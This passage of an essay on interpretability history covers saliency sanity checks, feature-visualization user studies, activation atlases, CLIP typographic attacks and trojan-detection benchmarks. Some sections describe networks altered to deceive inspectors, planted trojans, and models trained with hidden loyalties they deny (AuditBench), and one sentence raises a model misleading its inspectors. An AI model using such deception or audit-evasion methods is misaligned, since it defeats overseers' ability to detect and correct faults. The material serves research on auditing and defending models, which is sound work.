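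He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that start with one function and develop others from it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The last step would look arbitrary to someone who hadn't seen the earlier ones. Even when a neuron's history explains its responses, an auditor still needs to know about all of them.

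In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested another Qwen model, one that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 percent. They also traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output. They found that most neurons had either a single role or one dominant role, but concede that some are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

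A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) checked the first result on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Larger models needed more neurons to stay within the same 2.9 percent, though these were a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. If 3 percent of those 286,000 had no clear description, an auditor would have about 8,600 unexplained neurons for a single token. The group hasn't yet tested the 90 percent claim.

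The other main result from that autumn comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which was carried out through Anthropic's fellowship programme and studied what each neuron adds to a language model's output when it fires. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the writer of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. The automatic description of what makes it fire doesn't mention John.

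Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the 2017 result, because that result was about what makes a neuron fire. A comparable test of unit 55 would check which later neurons it supports. If it supported those for both cats and cars whenever it fired, the mixture would affect the network's answers as well as the unit's picture in a dictionary.

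They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so switching off one neuron at a time can still miss how the model stores the fact. But these neurons generally represented related concepts, which makes a fact spread across them easier to interpret than the snow example, where each channel could mainly represent something else.

Even if neurons mostly respond to one thing each, language models may have superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where there is more pressure to compress. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. InceptionV1 doesn't have one, so evidence from its neurons can't settle this.

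Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models by further training. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) reviewed the Goodfire results against the original safety case for this kind of research, which included explaining and anticipating unexpected harmful behaviour. A neuron that seems to have one function in ordinary text could have another that appears only after a rare trigger phrase, and an auditor who describes the neuron from ordinary text would miss the second function.

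## Whether the pictures and heatmaps can be trusted, from 2017

Even if every neuron had a single meaning, an auditor would still rely on a picture to learn that meaning and on attribution to learn what the neuron contributed. In late 2017, researchers began testing both. Some tests check whether an explanation is faithful, meaning it matches what the network computes, and others check whether it helps a person predict what the network will do.

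An explanation can describe a network accurately without helping people predict its behavior, or the reverse. A full list of a layer's attributions could be accurate and still not help a reader guess what happens when someone covers the puppy's ear. A heatmap that just outlined the main object in every photograph would often lead people to the right guess, because networks usually do respond to the main object. But it would contain no information about the network, and it would mislead someone auditing the husky classifier that relies on snow.

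Several of the early critics worked at Google Brain, including Dumitru Erhan, who had led the 2009 Montreal work on visualization, and Been Kim, who co-wrote three of the main critical papers. The critics mostly gave practical reasons for their work, such as debugging models, detecting bias, and using networks in medicine.

### One prediction, two heatmaps

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed a network in a way that should not have affected any explanation of its output. They took a small classifier of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and subtracted 1 from every pixel. They then cancelled the shift by adjusting the bias of each first-layer neuron, the constant it adds to its weighted sum. If a neuron computes w · x + b and the input moves by m, the new bias is b − w · m. The adjusted network has the same weights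 as the original and gives the same output for every digit.

Suppose a one-pixel network outputs 2x, where x is the pixel's value. If x is 0.8, the output is 1.6, and multiplying the pixel by the gradient of 2 gives an attribution of 1.6. After the shift, the pixel is −0.2, and a bias of 2 keeps the output at 1.6. The gradient is still 2, but the attribution is now −0.4, so the pixel seems to count against the answer instead of supporting it.

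Heatmaps of the gradient alone passed this test, but heatmaps of the gradient times the input failed. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. It passed when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the dataset and failed when the baseline was zero. When Kindermans and colleagues shifted the inputs by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients heatmaps with either baseline.

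The underlying problem is that attribution compares the input with a baseline that represents absence, and a pixel has no natural value for "absent". A black pixel may represent missing information or part of a black dog. The hidden-layer attributions in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* use an activation of zero as the baseline, which is easier to defend because a detector outputs zero when its feature is absent.

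### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran a more drastic test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). (Justin Gilmer had been the acting Distill editor for the Building Blocks article earlier that year.) They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, with random numbers, block by block from the output down, in 17 steps. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned about birds, so a heatmap that explained why it had recognized a junco should look completely different.

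Gradient heatmaps changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their gradients, much as Building Blocks did for its own heatmaps. But Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave practically the same heatmap for the trained network and the random one. Heatmaps from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the results of GradCAM and Guided Backprop, didn't change either.

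Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between. Randomizing the top layers scrambled the signs of the attributions almost immediately, but a person could still make out the bird after several more steps of randomization. This is because both methods multiply gradients by the input. If the background pixels are zero, their attributions are zero whatever the gradient is, so the outline of the object appears for any network.

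Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95 percent of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backprop's heatmaps still highlighted most of the digit. They compared this to an explanation of a CT scan that stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random. They also found that an edge detector, which doesn't use a network, produces images that look much like some heatmaps.

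The test gives good reason not to use a method that fails it for debugging, but passing proves very little. A program that used the weights as a random seed to scatter dots over the image would also pass.

Later researchers have kept using the randomization test but become more careful about its similarity scores. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same general pattern. Every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits one common measure of similarity, citing Binder and colleagues' finding that scores can stay misleadingly high because some of the image's structure survives the randomization. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested a newer method, SplitLRP, whose heatmaps hardly changed when the last three layers of a network were randomized.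 The paper treats the test as one diagnostic among several because of its known shortcomings.

Another way to check a heatmap is to remove the pixels it highlights and see whether the network does worse. But a photograph with grey holes is unlike anything the network trained on, so the holes themselves may cause the errors. Hooker and colleagues addressed this by retraining the network on the altered images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, reports that they found several methods performed about as well as a random ranking of the pixels. It also notes that even these tests depend on choices such as what fills the holes and how large they are.

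Researchers have also applied the randomization test to methods other than heatmaps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, and a standard analysis found apparently significant brain activity. The paper collects similar results for AI, where probes, sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits have produced plausible explanations of random networks. In its own demonstration, a probe on a language model with random weights could still predict to some extent whether a sentence from a film review was positive.

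The paper recommends also running every analysis on a random network as a baseline. This seems right, and it applies directly to the sparse dictionaries in the previous section. The comparison needs some care, though, because Adebayo and colleagues noted that an untrained network already transforms its input in useful ways. A finding that appears in both networks may be real, but an auditor can't use it to determine what the trained network learned.

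### Credit that depends on the order

Even when a heatmap depends on the weights in the right way, there may be no single correct way to divide the output among the inputs. Suppose a network's "husky" logit is the product of two activations, one for fur and one for a snout, so that it is high only if both are present. If fur is 2 and snout is 3, the logit is 6, and there is no single correct answer to how much of the 6 is due to the fur.

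Start with both at zero and add the fur. The logit is 2 × 0 = 0, so the fur has contributed nothing. Then add the snout and the logit jumps to 6, all of which goes to the snout. In the opposite order, the fur gets all the credit. Other routes from zero to the final values give other answers:

| How the inputs rise from zero | Credit to fur | Credit to snout |
|---|---|---|
| Fur first, then snout | 0 | 6 |
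| Snout first, then fur | 6 | 0 |
| Both together at steady rates | 3 | 3 |
| Fur steadily, snout slowly and then faster (3t² at time t) | 2 | 4 |

Integrated gradients would give the third row. Activation times gradient doesn't follow a route, and gives 6 to each, for a total of 12. Removing either one would lower the logit by 6, so these values are correct in that sense, even though their total looks wrong. This makes it the better answer for finding out what would happen if the fur disappeared, but not for dividing up the logit.

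*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every method of this kind depends on such choices, including the baseline and the route, and that researchers should report them with the heatmap. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

The Building Blocks team knew about this problem and wondered whether it made attribution "fundamentally flawed". They replied that it doesn't arise in the nearly linear step between adjacent layers. If the logit were 2 × fur + snout, the fur would contribute 4 and the snout 3 in any order. They also suggested that an interface could show how much an attribution depends on the route.

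This is a good reply for the last step of InceptionV1, which is linear. It is weaker for their main example, which traces the logits back to mixed4d, because the three mixed layers in between each set negative values to zero, and that is enough to bring the problem back. For instance, a neuron that computes max(0, fur + snout − 4) outputs 1 in this example, and whichever input comes second gets all the credit. For longer distances, the team relied on experience. They had found attribution from high-level features much more consistent than attribution from pixels, and didn't think the choice of route dominated the results, but they gave no measurements.

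### What people can predict from a visualization

Feature visualization avoids these problems because it doesn't divide credit. But if optimized images separate causes from correlates, as the 2017 article claimed, people who see them should be good at predicting when a neuron will fire.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well feature visualizations help people predict what activates a channel in InceptionV1. Participants saw up to nine images that strongly activated a channel and up to nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. The example images were feature visualizations made with the 2017 method in some trials and real photographs in others.

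In the first experiment, with 10 people, participants were right 82 percent of the time with feature visualizations, against 50 percent for guessing. With photographs they were right 92 percent of the time, and were faster and more confident. In a second experiment, with 23 people, participants again did better with photographs, and experts and lay people did not differ significantly. Participants did only slightly better on channels that the researchers had picked for their clear visualizations than on random ones, which counts against the suspicion that the published pictures are unrepresentative.

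The samples were small, and the task was deliberately easy because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's range. Photographs may also have an advantage when the task is about other photographs. Borowski and colleagues accept this but reasonably reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. An auditor looking for rare failures might instead want to know exactly which feature the channel responds to. If every bird in the dataset sits on a branch, participants can choose between two dataset photographs without ever needing to know whether the channel responds to the bird or the branch.

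The follow-up by Zimmermann and colleagues came closer to testing the causal claim. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, covering a different square in each with that square's average colour. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to a dog's eyes, and not to the rest of its face, should be able to do this. The researchers recruited 323 people online and also did the task themselves.

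| Example images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Feature visualizations | about 67% |
| Photographs, or a mixture of both | 66–67% |

Participants did better with any kind of example than with none, but the kind made no significant difference. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object is uncovered was right about 63 percent of the time, without any examples. The two experts, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

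This is fairly strong evidence that feature visualizations of InceptionV1 don't give people a special insight into causes, at least for this kind of intervention. But the squares were 90 pixels wide and covered about a sixth of a 224 × 224 image, so the task couldn't test fine distinctions. The 7-point gain over no examples is also an average of results that varied a lot between channels, and an auditor may care most about the few where the pictures are very clear or very misleading.

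In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the earlier kind of test. They repeated a version of the task with two other networks but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. Participants should have been right half the time, but they were right 60 percent of the time for one network and 54 percent for the other, apparently because the least activating images let them rule out a wrong answer.

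Borowski and colleagues used such images too, so their 82 and 92 percent are probably somewhat inflated. The gap between the two figures is harder to explain away, because it also appeared in a condition of their second experiment where participants saw only one strongly activating image and none showing what to rule out. Participants still did better with photographs, by about 73 percent to 65.

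Colin and colleagues designed a different test, in which people click where they think a feature will appear in a new photograph. They analysed responses from 377 participants to features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from six vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. An ordinary classifier trained on labelled photographs scored highest, at 86, where chance is 50. DINOv2, a general-purpose model that learned without labels, scored 71. People were most confident when describing DINOv2's features in words, but those descriptions agreed with each other least.

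That last result is the most worrying for oversight, because a reviewer who feels sure of an interpretation has little reason to check it. The study can't show how much feature visualization helped, since participants saw an optimized image, nine photographs and nine heatmaps together. It also scored the clicks against a heatmap, which may itself not be faithful to the model. The researchers rescored the clicks with a second attribution method and got broadly the same ranking of models.

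### Ordinary networks and networks built to mislead

All the experiments with people used unaltered networks. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) studied both ordinary networks and networks they had altered to deceive an inspector. Their paper opens with that year's open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.

For the ordinary case they used InceptionV1 and made feature visualizations of its output classes. If a visualization of "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, they reasoned, it should activate many of the same channels that a photograph of a cat does. For each layer they compared activations and computed a score equivalent to

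(s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

where s_vis is the average similarity between a visualization and photographs of its class, s_same is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the similarity between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that the network processes the visualization like another photograph of a cat. A score of 0 means that, to that layer, it is no more like a cat than a photograph of a pizza is.

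The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. This goes a little too far. A visualization that isolates causes is supposed to leave out the sofa and the carpet, so it should differ from photographs to some extent. They also tested classes rather than the hidden channels that most of the Distill work pictured. But a faithful picture of a cat should probably still activate the middle layers' eye and fur detectors in roughly the usual way.

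They also proved that an image that maximizes a neuron's activation can't guarantee much about the rest of the neuron's behaviour. For example, two neurons might each take one input x between 0 and 1, with the first outputting x and the second outputting x¹⁰. Both have their minimum at 0 and maximum at 1, so their visualizations are identical, but at x = 0.8 the first outputs 0.8 and the second about 0.11. The proof covers neural networks in general, and holds even if the user only wants to know whether an activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

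The participants in the 2020 experiment did something close to that and were mostly right. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns what a method can guarantee for every possible network, because trained networks may be far from the worst case. But an auditor who can't assume that they are needs something closer to a guarantee.

Geirhos and colleagues modified InceptionV1 so that the feature visualizations of its last layer showed unrelated pictures, including the Mona Lisa, while its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. They did much the same to a layer of another network with no loss of accuracy. Optimized images look so unlike photographs that a network can respond to the two differently, and the test on the unmodified InceptionV1 suggests that it already does so to some extent.

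These results don't show how often ordinary visualizations mislead, and the researchers weren't sure that anyone would do this in practice. But a company might want to hide something from a regulator, and Nguyen and colleagues had proposed feature visualization for use in testing AI applications. Geirhos and colleagues advise against relying on it when the auditor didn't train the model. Training a network on its own explanations, which the Building Blocks team had warned about, could conceivably produce a similar mismatch by accident. Alignment researchers raised a further objection to interpretability as a whole, which is that a capable model might mislead its inspectors of its own accord.

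For developers studying their own networks, Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualizations useful for exploration and for forming hypotheses, but not for confirming those hypotheses. They recommend combining the visualizations with real photographs, as Olah and his co-authors had done from the start, but note that someone with access to the model can also manipulate which photographs activate a neuron.

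## Activation atlases and the flaws they exposed, 2019

Google and OpenAI researchers published activation atlases in March 2019. The atlases use feature visualization as a source of hypotheses, roughly as Geirhos and colleagues later recommended. A researcher looks over a large map of pictures, notices something odd, and edits photographs to test the suspicion. Using this method, the team found that adding a picture of a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale could make InceptionV1 label the whale a great white shark.

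### Building the map

In 2017, Olah and his co-authors had almost no idea which combinations of neurons were worth visualizing. An atlas avoids this problem by using only combinations that occur when the network processes real photographs. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares neurons to letters and these common combinations to words.

To map one layer, the team:

1. ran a million ImageNet training photographs through the network and kept one activation vector from each, at a random position away from the edges
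2. gave every vector a place on a flat map with UMAP, a program that tries to keep similar vectors close together
3. drew a grid over the map and averaged the vectors in each cell
4. made an image for each average by optimization, and drew it larger where the cell held more vectors.

The optimization in the last step needed a new objective. Let v be the average vector for a cell and h the activation vector that the image produces at some position. The usual objective is the dot product h · v, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. To give more weight to the angle between the two vectors, the team multiplied this by a power of their cosine similarity:

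(h · v) · cos(h, v)ⁿ = (h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

Suppose v is (1, 1), meaning equal amounts of fur and snout. An image with both might produce (2, 2), and an image with a lot of fur and no snout might produce (5, 0). The dot products are 4 and 5, so by that measure the image without a snout scores higher. The cosine similarities are 1 and 0.71, so with n = 1 the scores become 4 and 3.5, and the image with both scores higher. The team also found, without fully understanding why, that the images often improved if they first rescaled the activations so that no direction varied much more than the others.

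Each cell also has a label, which is the class its activations support most on average. The team estimated this support with the attribution method from the Building Blocks article. In middle layers these labels can be rather chaotic. For example, a patch of bare ground might have the label "doormat" or "ant", because both turn up on the ground.

The atlas for mixed4c has animal heads in one corner. Below them are fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground, which gives way to sand and water. The opposite side has text and people. The team noticed, without having set out to test for it, that the people all have much the same skin colour, and suspected that this reflected the training photographs.

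### Comparing two classes

A map of everything a layer represents is hard to use for a question about one class, so the team also made class atlases, which keep only the activations that matter for that class. One way to choose them is to keep those that support the class more than any other, but this leaves fish out of the "snorkel" atlas, because fish activations support various fish classes even more. The alternative is to keep every activation that strongly supports "snorkel", whatever else it supports.

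Google's blog post *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes a class atlas for "red fox" that contains pointy ears, white snouts and red fur, but also wooded or snowy backgrounds. As with the invented husky example, an auditor would still have to edit the snow out of some photographs to test whether the network depends on it.

To see how the network distinguishes two classes, the team calculated each activation's attribution to both and plotted the difference horizontally. A picture of open water that adds 1.5 to "scuba diver" and 1.4 to "snorkel" would go near the middle, while one that adds 2 and 0.3 would go far to the right. The vertical position only groups similar pictures.

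### A locomotive, a baseball and some noodles

In the comparison of "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the snorkel side had clear tubes and bird-like creatures. The scuba side had shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic, which also strongly supported "steam locomotive". According to The Verge's report *A new tool from Google and OpenAI*, this puzzled the researchers, so they added a picture of a locomotive to a photograph of a snorkeler. The network changed its answer to "scuba diver".

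They proposed that the network uses its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. This is plausible, but the patch shows only that a locomotive counts as evidence for a scuba diver. Removing the tank from photographs of divers would test the explanation more directly.

In the comparison of "grey whale" and "great white shark", one picture on the shark side resembled a baseball. The team concluded that the same detector responds to a baseball's red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. A small baseball pasted onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

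Some made-up logits show how the size of the patch can have this effect. Suppose each unit of baseball adds 2 to the shark logit and 5 to the baseball logit:

| Size of baseball | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 0 | Grey whale |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 5 | Great white shark |
| 3 | 8 | 13 | 15 | Baseball |

The shark score is only slightly below the whale score, so even a weak side effect of adding the baseball can raise the shark score enough to change the classification. This also suggests why the attack works well on classes that the network already represents similarly.

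The team's other example compared a frying pan and a wok. The pictures on the wok side included noodles, and adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan could make the model classify it as a wok. The effect was weaker, as the team expected, because the noodles were nearer the middle of the plot. They suspected that the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans, but they didn't report a count.

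The noodles and the baseball mislead the network in different ways. The network apparently confuses the baseball's stitching with teeth because they look alike, whereas noodles don't look like a wok but are often found in one. OpenAI found the noodles especially interesting because a cue that is correlated with the right answer without causing it resembles the errors behind unfair or biased decisions. The noodles are also much more likely to cause accidental errors, because people do cook noodles in frying pans, while photos of whales rarely include a giant baseball.

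### How often the patches worked

A single edited photograph is weak evidence, so the team tested sets of ten sample patches on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about two in five photographs, and in about half when the team could choose the most effective size and the best of the four corners. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, since covering part of a whale might be enough to stop the network from labeling it a whale.

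The improvement from choosing the best corner is surprisingly small. If a patch worked 40 percent of the time in each corner, independently of the others, at least one corner would work for 87 percent of photographs. If the team chose the corner separately for each photograph, the much lower actual figure suggests that some photographs are easy to flip from almost any corner and others are hard to flip from any.

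OpenAI's announcement gives higher success rates, 45 percent for the noodles and up to 93 percent for some of the attacks that exploit reused detectors. These rates are for individual patches, so they are compatible with the overall rate of 2 in 5. The announcement doesn't say whether its figures are based on the best corner and size, which could also explain some of the difference.

### What this proves about auditing

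These experiments are some of the best evidence from the Distill years that looking inside a network can help people find faults. The team didn't know about the locomotive or baseball faults beforehand, and accuracy figures were unlikely to reveal them. The team also checked their claim on edited photographs, so it doesn't depend on whether the pictures are faithful. Olah told The Verge that ordinary tests are limited by what people already know can go wrong, and that atlases could help with "surfacing unknown-unknown problems".

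But the team's own caveats limit how far this goes:

- Adversarial patches, which a program optimizes to fool the network, work far more reliably.
- Many pairs of classes reveal no such flaw, and some of the suspicious pictures have no effect when the team tries them as patches.
- The team tested only InceptionV1.
- Someone who wanted to find these patches systematically would probably do better with another method.

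The comparison with adversarial patches is less damaging than it sounds. An optimized patch shows that the network can be fooled, but it may not explain the error in a way that applies to other photographs. The finding that the network treats noodles as evidence for a wok does, and a developer could respond by collecting photographs of noodles in frying pans.

The lack of a systematic search is a bigger problem for an auditor. InceptionV1's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, and spending one minute on each would take about four years of full-time work. The team chose its examples because they were striking, and it had no list of the model's real flaws to compare them with. We therefore don't know whether the atlases revealed most of the serious faults or only a few amusing ones.

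### What an atlas leaves out

An atlas can only contain activations from the photographs used to make it. The team usually used a million, although 100,000 were often enough for a good map. Rare things can easily be missing. If an object appears in one photograph in 100,000 and covers a twentieth of it, a million photographs include the object about ten times. But the atlas samples only one random position from each photograph, so on average it would include just 0.5 activation vectors from the object.

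Even if the sample includes the object, averaging can hide it. Suppose a cell contains nine vectors of (10, 0), for water, and one of (0, 10), for something unexpected. The average is (9, 1), so the picture will look like water. A finer grid might separate them, but the choice of grid is somewhat arbitrary, and the layout depends on the settings of UMAP or t-SNE. The team also tried several standard clustering methods but rejected them, partly because the resulting pictures looked worse and were harder to interpret. That makes sense for an exploratory tool, though a picture that is harder to interpret may be more accurate.

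The flat map loses other information too. Two neighbouring cells may be connected in ways that two dimensions can't show, and a smooth path from water to beach to cliffs may not be smooth in the original 512 dimensions. The map also doesn't help people think of combinations absent from the sample, such as a whale with a baseball, which the team had to come up with themselves.

Atlases of different layers or different models don't line up, so a developer who retrains InceptionV1 to fix the noodle problem can't lay the new atlas over the old one to see what changed. The team considered this one reason atlases were still "inadequate" for helping researchers improve their models.

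### CLIP and the written word

The next well-known flaws were found in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text and released in early 2021. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP using feature visualization and the images that most activated each neuron, while Carter made activation atlases of the model. They found neurons that respond to a concept in almost any form, including one that fires for a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man.

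This makes CLIP versatile but also easy to fool. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Multimodal neurons*, explains that a neuron for finance responds to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". Writing "$$$" over a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. Handwritten labels on real objects often work too, so the attack needs only pen and paper.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* measures the effect of attacks on 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs, with the text printed in the same eight places on each. The classifier built on CLIP was right 74.2 percent of the time before the attacks.

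| Intended label | Added text | Pixels changed | Success rate | How the researchers found the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.6% | 95.4% | Inspecting neurons |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.3% | 62.2% | Trying class names |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.4% | 46.5% | Inspecting neurons |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 7.0% | 36.4% | Inspecting neurons |

The last column suggests that interpretability doesn't deserve all the credit for finding the attacks. Inspecting neurons led to "trash", "meow" and "$$$", which are not ImageNet class names. But trying short class names one by one, with no knowledge of the neurons, also led to "shark", "pizza", "rifle" and several other successful attacks. According to the article's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read and proposed the attacks.

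The neurons also revealed more troubling associations. One responded to images of the words "terrorism" and "attack" and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". To check that this wasn't an accident of looking at one neuron, the researchers compared CLIP's whole activation vectors for images of different words. Among words that don't contain "terror", the vector for "Muslims" was the closest to the one for "Terrorist". An auditor would want to know about this even if nobody attacked the model. OpenAI hoped that finding such associations early would let developers prevent harm.

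Goh and colleagues also found limits to reading neurons. CLIP could often recognize that one of their own photographs was taken in San Francisco, and could sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but they couldn't find a San Francisco neuron. The information must be in the activations in some other form.

Their article also helps distinguish a reused detector from a polysemantic neuron. The baseball and the shark's mouth share a visible pattern. The researchers considered whether unit 55 in InceptionV1 might likewise respond to a likeness between cat eyes and car headlights. They ruled this out because the unit's feature visualizations show a complete cat's head with whiskers, as well as the chrome and corners of a car. An auditor who knows that a detector responds to red stitching might guess what else would activate it, but knowing that unit 55 responds to cats gives no hint that it also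 responds to cars.

### Planting flaws to see who finds them

The atlas team couldn't measure what it had missed because nobody knew all the flaws in InceptionV1. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, solved this by putting flaws into a network themselves. They planted 12 trojans, which are hidden rules linking a trigger to a wrong label, in an ImageNet classifier called ResNet50:

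- Four used a small patch, such as a smiley face that turns anything into a "bullfrog".
- Four used a style, such as restyling the whole photograph to look like jellybeans.
- Four used an ordinary object, such as a fork that makes the network answer "cicada".

The researchers planted each rule by altering or relabelling about 1 in 3,000 training images for the patches and styles, and about 1 in 1,500 for the objects. The patches worked on 92 to 98 percent of new photographs, but the objects worked on only 31 to 43 percent. The network's accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

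They first tried 16 attribution methods on photographs that contained the patches, which a real auditor could not count on having. Most struggled to highlight the patch better than a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image one at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector.

They then tested nine methods that generate images of a possible trigger. They showed the images to 1,000 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. With images from any single method, people were right less than 50 percent of the time on average. They did best when shown images from all nine methods together, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant, and nothing worked well for the styles.

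The standard 2017 version of feature visualization, which represents the image as waves, was among the worst methods. Visualizing the output for the affected class worked much better when a small network generated the image. Visualizing ten inner neurons that strongly supported the class was less effective than visualizing the class itself, probably because many neurons together detect a trigger and most of each neuron's visualization is unrelated to it.

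The benchmark didn't include atlases, which might help because they show combinations of neurons. But an atlas made from ordinary photographs couldn't reveal the smiley face, because it doesn't appear in them. It might reveal the fork, since forks appear in ImageNet photographs. Casper and colleagues warn against reading too much into low scores on 12 trojans and a multiple-choice survey. They add that a trojan is usually a very strong association, so real flaws may be harder to find.

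They also automated the kind of attack that the atlas team had designed by hand. Their program optimizes a synthetic patch that fools the network, searches 265,457 natural images for ones that produce similar activations, then tests the best candidates. It found working patches for all nine earlier attacks of this kind that they knew of, including the three from the atlas article, without a person choosing what to try. They used a different network, ResNet-18, so the weaknesses between these pairs of classes are probably not peculiar to InceptionV1.

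When the researchers ran the program on 5,000 pairs of similar classes, 6.9 percent of the patches it selected fooled the network at least half the time. Simply cutting patches from the middle of photographs of the intended class worked better, at 10.4 percent. But the success rate is a poor measure of how useful a flaw is to know about. A developer learns almost nothing from pasting a piece of a real shark onto a whale, whereas the program's successes included cats that made the network label envelopes as "cartons" and black-and-white birds that pushed its answer towards "killer whale", which do reveal something about how the network decides.

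The next year, a competition at a machine-learning security conference used the benchmark. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report that the entries set a new record, but that helping people identify trojans reliably was still difficult.

### From looking to searching

Researchers now automate much of the search for spurious cues. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a method that traces which internal features an image classifier uses for each class and counts how often those features appear together in a mixture of three datasets. If the classifier relies on a feature that rarely appears with the class, that feature is a suspected spurious cue. Noodles would qualify if a classifier relied on them for "wok" but they were rare in a broader collection of wok photographs. The method flags such cues for "freight car" and "hummingbird"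 without anyone labelling the features or looking through pictures. Like an atlas, it still needs photographs that contain the cue.

Words written in an image can still mislead CLIP. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) finds the problem in CLIP and in chat models that use CLIP to process images. *Dyslexify* (2025) attributes much of this vulnerability to a small number of attention heads, parts of the network that move information between positions in the image. Switching these heads off makes CLIP much more resistant without further training. An attacker who knows about the defence might design an image to get around it, a possibility the paper leaves for future work. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) argues that this way of finding the heads gets less precise in deeper models,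 and proposes an alternative that also needs no labelled examples.

This is progress over the atlas team's work, since nobody in 2019 removed the baseball problem from InceptionV1. But researchers knew what to look for, because the flaw had been well known since 2021.

The evidence so far favours other tools for finding unknown flaws in language models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country, in 56 models that deny it when asked. They gave an AI investigator various sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write many different prompts for the tested model, so they relied on its answers rather than its internals. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It was easier to detect in models that had learned it from synthetic documents than in models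 that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confessing made it harder to detect.

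## The 2019 case for interpretability as a safety strategy

The atlas team found the baseball and the noodles by looking through pictures until something seemed odd. Eight months later, in November 2019, Hubinger wrote in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that Olah's team at OpenAI wanted to be able to do audits without having to "get lucky". The post is Hubinger's interpretation of why Olah thought interpretability could help make AGI safe, but Olah replied that it was a "pretty accurate" description of his views at the time. He asked readers to credit the newer ideas to the wider group around Distill, though not everyone in that group shared his opinions on safety.

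Hubinger lists four reasons in Olah's order of importance:

1. Developers could audit a model before relying on it.
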